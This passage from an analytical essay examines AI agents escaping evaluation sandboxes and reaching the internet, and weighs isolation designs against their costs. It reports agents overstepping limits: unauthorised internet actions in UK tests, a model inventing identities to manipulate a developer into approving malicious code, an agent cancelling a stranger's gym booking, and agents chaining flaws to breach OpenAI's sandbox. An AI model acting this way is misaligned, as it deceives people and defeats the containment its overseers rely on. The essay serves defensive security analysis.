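In five of these six cases, agents could reach the internet without defeating any control, at least at first. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly concludes that in most of the incidents it reviewed, agents used network access that somebody had provided deliberately or left open by mistake.

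### The UK tests with the internet switched on

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents took unauthorised action on the internet in 10 of 122 AISI test runs (8.2%). Allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 15%. In one case, an Anthropic model invented online identities to persuade a software developer to approve malicious code. AISI gave the agents live internet access on purpose, so these results don't measure how often a boundary fails.

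According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards. The 8.2% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary products. It is more useful as a warning about what can happen when similar tests have an open connection. If a company mistakenly left the internet on during 1,000 runs like these, it might expect about 80 to include an unauthorised action.

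Access granted deliberately can cause trouble outside laboratories too. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a consumer's agent that discovered a gym's booking system would let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and cancelled a stranger's without being asked. A network boundary wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job. The gym needed to check whether each user was allowed to cancel a given reservation.

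### Whether a sandbox can be enough

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses other people's arguments on this question. His account of the OpenAI breach contains evidence for both sides. The agents chained together several previously unknown flaws, which suggests that capable agents can get through professional software. But when OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, it left unpatched a flaw that had been public for weeks, which suggests ordinary carelessness.

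Several security specialists mostly blame carelessness. The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that the OpenAI case "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such incidents could happen but didn't take basic precautions. Alderson, a technology blogger, points out that Anthropic only recently set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which implies that they didn't before.

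This view fits the cases in which somebody left a connection open, and Anthropic agrees that its break-ins wouldn't have happened if the evaluations had been offline as intended. It is harder to test against the OpenAI breach. Coder's chief executive tried to grade OpenAI's sandbox with the taxonomy of sandbox defences, but found too little information about most layers in the early public disclosures. The reasoning can also become circular, because if every escape counts as proof that the sandbox was badly configured, no evidence could show that a properly configured one had failed.

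Other specialists think that capable agents will find flaws in any complex boundary. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a tester's account of GPT 5.6-Cyber, which succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such a model. The tester blames the amount of software exposed to attack, including ordinary features such as a display. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the start-up AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product. Karliner's team presented seven case studies of escapes from coding tools' sandboxes, in which trusted software outside the sandbox acted on the agent's output.

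These findings show that particular products had flaws, not that every boundary has a flaw an agent can eventually find. AIR and Pillar Security also both have a commercial interest in publicising them. The best response is to make the boundary simpler. An agent can't exploit a package mirror it can't contact, or a display the virtual machine doesn't have. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, likes to begin by asking why a computer is connected to the internet at all.

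Keirstead, a security specialist, describes such a design in The Stack. The agent requests packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who put them in a read-only location. For high-security tests, he would add a hardware data diode. The alert in June shows that OpenAI had some monitoring, although Keirstead said it appeared to have none. His point about the network doesn't depend on that claim.

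Sceptics can answer that even this sandbox must produce something useful, and that its output can cause harm after it leaves. Karliner argues that the security boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence of prompt injections that models will copy and pass on, though he knows of none outside a laboratory. A data diode that lets results out would let such text out too. A fixed form, like the one between the two email agents, would reduce this risk but won't work when the output is a large piece of code.

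Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. It believes proper isolation would have prevented its break-ins, but it regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers, because models should behave well when the others fail. Models that act harmfully in 30% of runs of a difficult test are not yet a strong layer, so for now tests like these have to rely mostly on isolation.

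### What isolation costs

Strict isolation is easiest to justify for an evaluation that doesn't need the internet. Even then, a model may behave differently in an offline replica than it would on the real internet. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, so it may learn less about how its models use live websites. It has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realistic tests against the risks of internet access.

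Companies lose more by holding back agents that do ordinary work. Anthropic argues that as agents take on jobs that once needed a person or a team, companies lose enough by not deploying them that adoption makes sense, provided that companies can make the products safe. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the companies that buy them face the same choice.

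Weak isolation is expensive too. Karliner notes that nobody knows what preventing the breach would have cost OpenAI. After the breach, OpenAI reported significant engineering costs and delayed research, and it moved staff to security, safety and alignment work.

A company that can't prove its boundary is nearly perfect can often still use the agent if it limits what a breach could expose. Suppose the invoicing company runs 50 bug-fixing tasks a day and has seen 300 clean runs. The 1% limit still allows one breach every two days. To show that breaches happen at most once a year, the company would need about 55,000 clean runs, which would take three years. If the sandbox contains only a temporary copy of the code and a key to one branch, a breach every two days would be a nuisance, and the company might accept that risk while it improves the boundary. But one breach could be a disaster if the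 sandbox also contains the key that publishes the program to customers. Moving that key somewhere the agent can't reach, directly or through another system, might take an afternoon.
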